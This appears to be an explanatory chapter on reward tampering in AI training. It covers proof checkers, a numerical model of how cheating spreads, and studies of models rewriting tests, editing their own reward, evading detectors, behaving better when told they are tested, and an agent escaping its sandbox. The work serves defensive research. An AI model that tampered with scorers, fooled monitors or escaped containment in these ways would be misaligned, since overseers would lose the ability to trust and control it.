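A biased scorer can affect many models. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. Nobody had tampered with the reward model, but it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention these creatures, OpenAI trained further models on the resulting answers, and several versions developed a fixation. The goblins were easy to notice, but a slight preference for flattery could have lasted much longer.

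Models may also learn to follow a scorer's preferences when they conflict with what people ask for. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions during training.

Developers can still calibrate a scorer on answers with known errors. But much like Roger and colleagues' trusted set, these answers can cover only questions that people understand. A scorer that does well on them may do worse on a research plan that no reviewer can fully follow, and developers need the scorer most for plans like that.

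### Proofs checked by computer

Some tasks allow much stronger checking. Roger and colleagues give successful proofs as an example of an outcome that training can reward without relying on indirect measurements. A *proof checker* such as Lean takes a statement in a formal language and a proposed proof, and verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. Its kernel, the program that makes the final decision, is small enough for experts to inspect and rewrite independently.

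A formal proof checker such as Lean is probably the closest thing AI training has to an accurate meter. The checker reads the entire proof, so hidden events in the outside world can't make a bad proof pass. An invalid proof stays invalid even if the model knows it is being tested, and a persuasive comment beside a faulty step has no effect on the checker. The developer still has to protect the checker's software and make sure the proof uses no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

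The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants a program $f$ that sorts any list $L$, and asks for a proof that the output is in ascending order:

$$f(L)_i \le f(L)_j \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

If a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. The proof that it does so is correct, even though the program is useless. The developer also needed to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

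Mistakes in mathematical statements can be harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions make proofs easier to write, but a reader who assumes the usual meaning could misunderstand a theorem. An author might also add conditions that nothing can meet. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true because no such numbers exist.

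Someone still has to judge whether the statement being proved is the right one, and that person can make mistakes or be persuaded. But a statement may take ten lines when its proof takes thousands, so proof checking greatly reduces how much people have to judge. People should write or approve the statement before the model starts, because a model that can choose the statement can quickly earn the reward by picking an easier one.

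Developers can also test a statement before using it by checking whether any programs they know are bad, such as the one that returns an empty list, satisfy it. For an important result, two people could formalise the same request separately and have the checker verify a proof that their versions are equivalent, though this can't catch a misunderstanding they share.

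## Why a system in training differs from a dishonest customer

When a customer slows down an electricity meter, the only direct effect on them is a smaller bill. They may do it again or tell the neighbours, but each neighbour still decides whether to join in. By contrast, when a model in training tampers with its scorer and gets a high reward, the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make that behaviour more likely, and every later episode runs on the adjusted weights.

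### How a rare trick takes over

Suppose honest work on some task succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.6. Tampering always earns 1.0 but leaves the work undone. At the start, the model tampers in 1 episode out of 100,000. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of tampering by $e$ to the power of the difference in reward, so after $n$ updates

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{(1.0-0.6)\,n}$$

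where $p_n$ is the share of episodes with tampering. The odds are even when $e^{0.4n}$ reaches about 100,000, which takes $\ln(100{,}000)/0.4 \approx 29$ updates.

| Updates | Episodes with tampering | Average reward | Tasks really done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 0.61 | 58% |
| 25 | 18% | 0.67 | 49% |
| 29 | 52% | 0.81 | 29% |
| 35 | 92% | 0.97 | 5% |

A developer who watched only the average reward would notice almost nothing for the first 20 updates. After that the reward climbs quickly, which looks like training is going well.

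The figure of 29 depends on the size of the updates, so it isn't a forecast. Training also can't reinforce tampering that never happens. If each update used 1,000 episodes, the first case would take about 100 updates to appear. But a long run of ten million episodes would contain about 100 cases even if the rate never rose.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of growth in real language models. The models solve an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, the test is in another, and the model can edit both. Passing the test earns the reward, but the researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly when the model has cheated.

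Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained the resistant models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these contained cheating that o4-mini had come up with unprompted and that passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero and finished at 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

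The formula can't explain the models that resisted, since it predicts that cheating will eventually take over from any starting rate above zero. Perhaps those models tried cheating so rarely that training had no examples of it to reinforce. The experiment does show that a small share of bad examples can be enough to start the process, at least in some models.

The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of the same Qwen model's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to rewrite the test in the puzzle, but on HumanEval it cheated by writing expected answers into the code, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to rewrite a test.

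### Learning the shortcut instead of the task

A shortcut can also stop a system from learning the task in the first place. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents in a small grid world where they had to use a key to get through a door. Besides the reward for finishing, they received an internal reward for satisfying four "needs", such as the need to pick something up. If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the internal reward at each step is the fall in

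$$V = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

An automated search had chosen weights that helped agents learn, and with those weights all 20 runs solved the task. Metoyer then added a free action that set every need to zero, a way of tampering with the scorer's inputs. With that action available, only 4 of 20 runs solved the task, and the agents learned less on average than agents with no internal reward.

The agents gained very little in exchange. Agents with the free action averaged 0.637 in internal reward per episode, out of a maximum of 0.640, compared with 0.592 for agents without it.

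The agents weren't pressing the button constantly, either. Late in training they pressed it in 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among their seven actions. A more likely explanation for the collapse is that the button immediately gave the agent the internal reward it would otherwise have received for picking up the key and opening the door, so that reward stopped guiding it towards either. Metoyer tested one exploit in one small world, but publicly registered the prediction of a collapse before running the test.

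### From small cheats to larger ones

A model may start tampering without ever having been rewarded for it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first to demonstrate this. Researchers trained a model in stages that each rewarded a worse kind of cheating, from agreeing with the user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code for its own reward, which it had never had in training. It rewrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those. A model without this training made no attempt in 100,000 trials.

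A rate of 45 in 32,768 is only 0.14%, but in the example above, a model that started there would reach even odds after about 17 updates instead of 29. By the rule for random checks, a model that made zero attempts in 100,000 trials could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 100,000, which is above the example's starting point.

Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and general harmlessness training made no significant difference. The set-up was artificial, since Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan. The models are also long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

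In 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training. As Rogero recounts, models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

*Inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, worked better. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it is following an instruction, so the training does less to make it cheat without permission. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) says the technique works by cutting the link between the faulty rewards and the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Rogero cautions that the technique has known gaps and that researchers do not understand well why it works. Anthropic recommends it only as one protection among several.

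Telling the model it may cheat also doesn't repair the reward channel. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on their most susceptible model. Cheating almost disappeared once they removed the instruction, but the model's real performance on the puzzle dropped early in training and only partly recovered. The model doesn't practise the task in episodes it spends cheating, even with permission.

### Why a 40% detection rate isn't enough

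The developer could give detected tampering a reward of 0. If a detector catches a share $d$ of tampering attempts, tampering earns $1-d$ on average, so honest work earns more once $d$ exceeds 0.4.

A detector's 89% catch rate is an average over the methods the model now uses to tamper. Training changes that mix of methods, so the rate alone doesn't show that the detector is good enough.

Suppose 99% of the tampering is crude, and the detector catches 90% of it. The other 1% is subtle, and the detector catches 5%. Crude tampering earns 0.1 on average and dies out. Subtle tampering earns 0.95 and grows:

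| Updates | Episodes with tampering | Share of tampering detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 720,000 | 55% |
| 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 7% |
| 20 | 1 in 9,100 | 5% |
| 46 | about half | 5% |

Tampering falls by 86% in five updates, which makes the detector look successful, but it then starts to rise again while alerts keep falling for some time. Rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag creates the same pressure to avoid detection. In both cases, safety requires the detector to catch more than 40% of the least detectable kind of misbehavior.

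*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that failed in this way. An agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes.

The researchers then trained a detector, which caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. They used the detector to penalise a new agent during training, and ended any episode in which it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes and went undetected in 46% of all episodes, so the detector caught only about 45% of the tampering, down from 100%. The new agent moved both blocks a little at a time, whereas ordinary agents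 moved one block straight to its destination.

Penalties can work if every way of cheating is detectable. In the arithmetic puzzle, every way of cheating changes a file, so comparing the files before and after reveals it. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties cut the cheating to below 20% while the model's real performance kept improving. A larger penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. Few tasks for coding agents are as simple as this.

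### Tasks with no honest solution

The 40% threshold depends on honest work earning a reward of 0.6. On an impossible task, honest work earns 0, so tampering earns more on average at any detection rate below 100%. With no detection, tampering on such a task reaches a probability of 50% after 12 updates instead of 29.

In the evaluation behind the July 2026 incident, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

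Impossible tasks had also entered training by accident. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, it tried to break into the service that supplied its software packages. The attempt failed, but in other training episodes agents that probed their surroundings got a reward.

OpenAI's charts show such probing rising over part of a training run. Agents' unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with each other, rose sharply. Reinforcement would produce this pattern, but OpenAI has no comparison run in which probing went unrewarded, so some of the increase may reflect growing skill. The puzzle experiment is better evidence about the cause, though it used much weaker models.

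Besides removing impossible tasks, developers can reward the agent for honestly reporting any that remain. If a correct report that a task can't be done earns 0.6, the detection threshold goes back to 40%. The scorer then has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, or the agent may learn to give up on the hard ones.

### Designs that remove the gain from tampering

Several research groups have looked for ways of training in which tampering earns nothing, even if nobody detects it.

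Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that judges every plan by the reward function it has *now*. An ordinary agent at time $k$ tries to maximise the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta^R$, the settings of the reward function. Suppose the current function gives +1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, and the agent could flip a switch that makes rocks worth +1 as well. One possible plan is to flip the switch and then deliver one diamond and two rocks. The ordinary agent uses the changed function and values this plan at 1 + 2 = 3. The redesigned agent uses the current function and values it at 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the switch alone.

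An agent that foresees how a changed reward function would alter its later actions has a reason to protect the current one, even when that function is wrong and the developer wants to correct it. In the grid world where the function mistakenly rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. This version has no reason to resist correction, so it doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

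These mathematical results hold only if the reward function affects nothing else in the world. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function for another reason, such as to convince others that it will cooperate. The design also assumes that the agent consults a reward function when it plans. Language models in training usually don't, and the trainer reinforces their behavior according to whatever number it receives.

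Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply a similar idea to the training process itself. Their program decides whether an agent should learn from a new experience:

1. It checks whether the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's own reward model predicted. If it doesn't, the agent learns from the experience as usual.
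2. If it does, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of what is valuable.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. A copy of the agent that learns from those 5 points keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. The current estimates give that behaviour a low score, so the program discards the experience.

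The method did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven environments (four grid worlds and three simulated robots). Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the program rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

Accurate estimates are hard to get. The agent first needs examples free of cheating, and without them it cheated as much as an ordinary agent. If its early estimates already give the wrong thing a high value, like the power-ups in the boat race, the method won't help. The method also made training on the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, and training two copies of a frontier model for every surprising episode would be very expensive. A simpler variant, which froze the early reward model and skipped the comparison, did just as well in five of the seven environments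 but failed badly where the early model was wrong.

*Decoupled approval*, a method from Uesato and colleagues, separates an act of tampering from the reward for it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one, a supervisor evaluates the other, and training applies the supervisor's feedback only to the evaluated action.

Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 0.6 and tampering 0, and an act of tampering adds 1.0 to whatever feedback arrives next:

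| Action carried out | Feedback if the agent asked about work | Feedback if it asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tampering | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In ordinary training, the agent always gets feedback on the action it carried out, so it sees only 0.6 for work and 1.0 for tampering, and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, it sees all four combinations. Work scores 0.6 more than tampering in both rows, so on average training favours work however often the agent tampers.

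| Agent in the apple world | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor's approval, not decoupled | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The ranges cover two learning algorithms. The better version of decoupled approval tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that seeks only immediate approval has no reason to make a detour to the blocks, although it will use them if it passes by.

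The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action equally. A script that reports success for everything would do less harm than usual under this method, because it would favour no action over another. But an agent that found a way to raise the feedback only on questions about tampering would learn to tamper again.

The method also needs a supervisor who can judge an action that never took place, including its long-term effects. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. For a coding agent, a person or model would have to assess each proposed command without seeing its result. Developers use tests largely to avoid making such judgements.

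### Better dispositions or stronger locks

Developers can also try to train models that don't tamper even when they could. Current models differ widely in this respect. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 of them for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so models from the same company also differ.

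Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than tampering. It includes, for example, a case in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

The case for working on a model's dispositions first is that security controls fail. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and then got onto the internet. A model that never looks for a way out may be safer behind weak controls than a model determined to escape is behind strong ones. A good disposition also stays with the model when a customer runs it on a computer that the developer doesn't control.

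The main objection is that the developer trains the disposition through the same reward channel. For example, OpenAI plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. Those reward models are also scorers that a model in training can learn to fool.

In the worked example, a model's tampering rate rises from 0.8% to 50% after about 12 updates if the channel stays open. Starting with a better-disposed model, whose initial rate is 100 times lower, delays this by only another 12 updates, because the odds of tampering grow exponentially. Locking the scorer so that tampering earns no more reward than honest work stops the growth. A very low initial rate also helps because tampering may never occur during the run, and then it is never rewarded.

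Low rates in tests also call for caution, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it was told in a single sentence that it was taking a benchmark, and models might recognize Gray Swan's scenarios as tests too. A developer also can't assume that a disposition will withstand temptations that were missing from its training. Metoyer's search found a reward that worked well in every environment it used, but none of those environments contained the free action.

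The best evidence that good initial dispositions can keep a model honest, even when it can tamper with the scorer, comes from the arithmetic puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example from the 15,599 used to prepare the model, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model could still edit the test file, and a false pass still earned the full reward, but cheating stayed near zero throughout training. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

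But the researchers could find the bad examples only because they could check the arithmetic exactly, with a program the model couldn't alter. Their original filter relied on the test that the model could edit, and it let all the cheating through. Developers who want to train good dispositions therefore need at least one measurement that the model can't corrupt. It doesn't have to cover every episode, since in this experiment a single check of the examples before reinforcement learning was enough.
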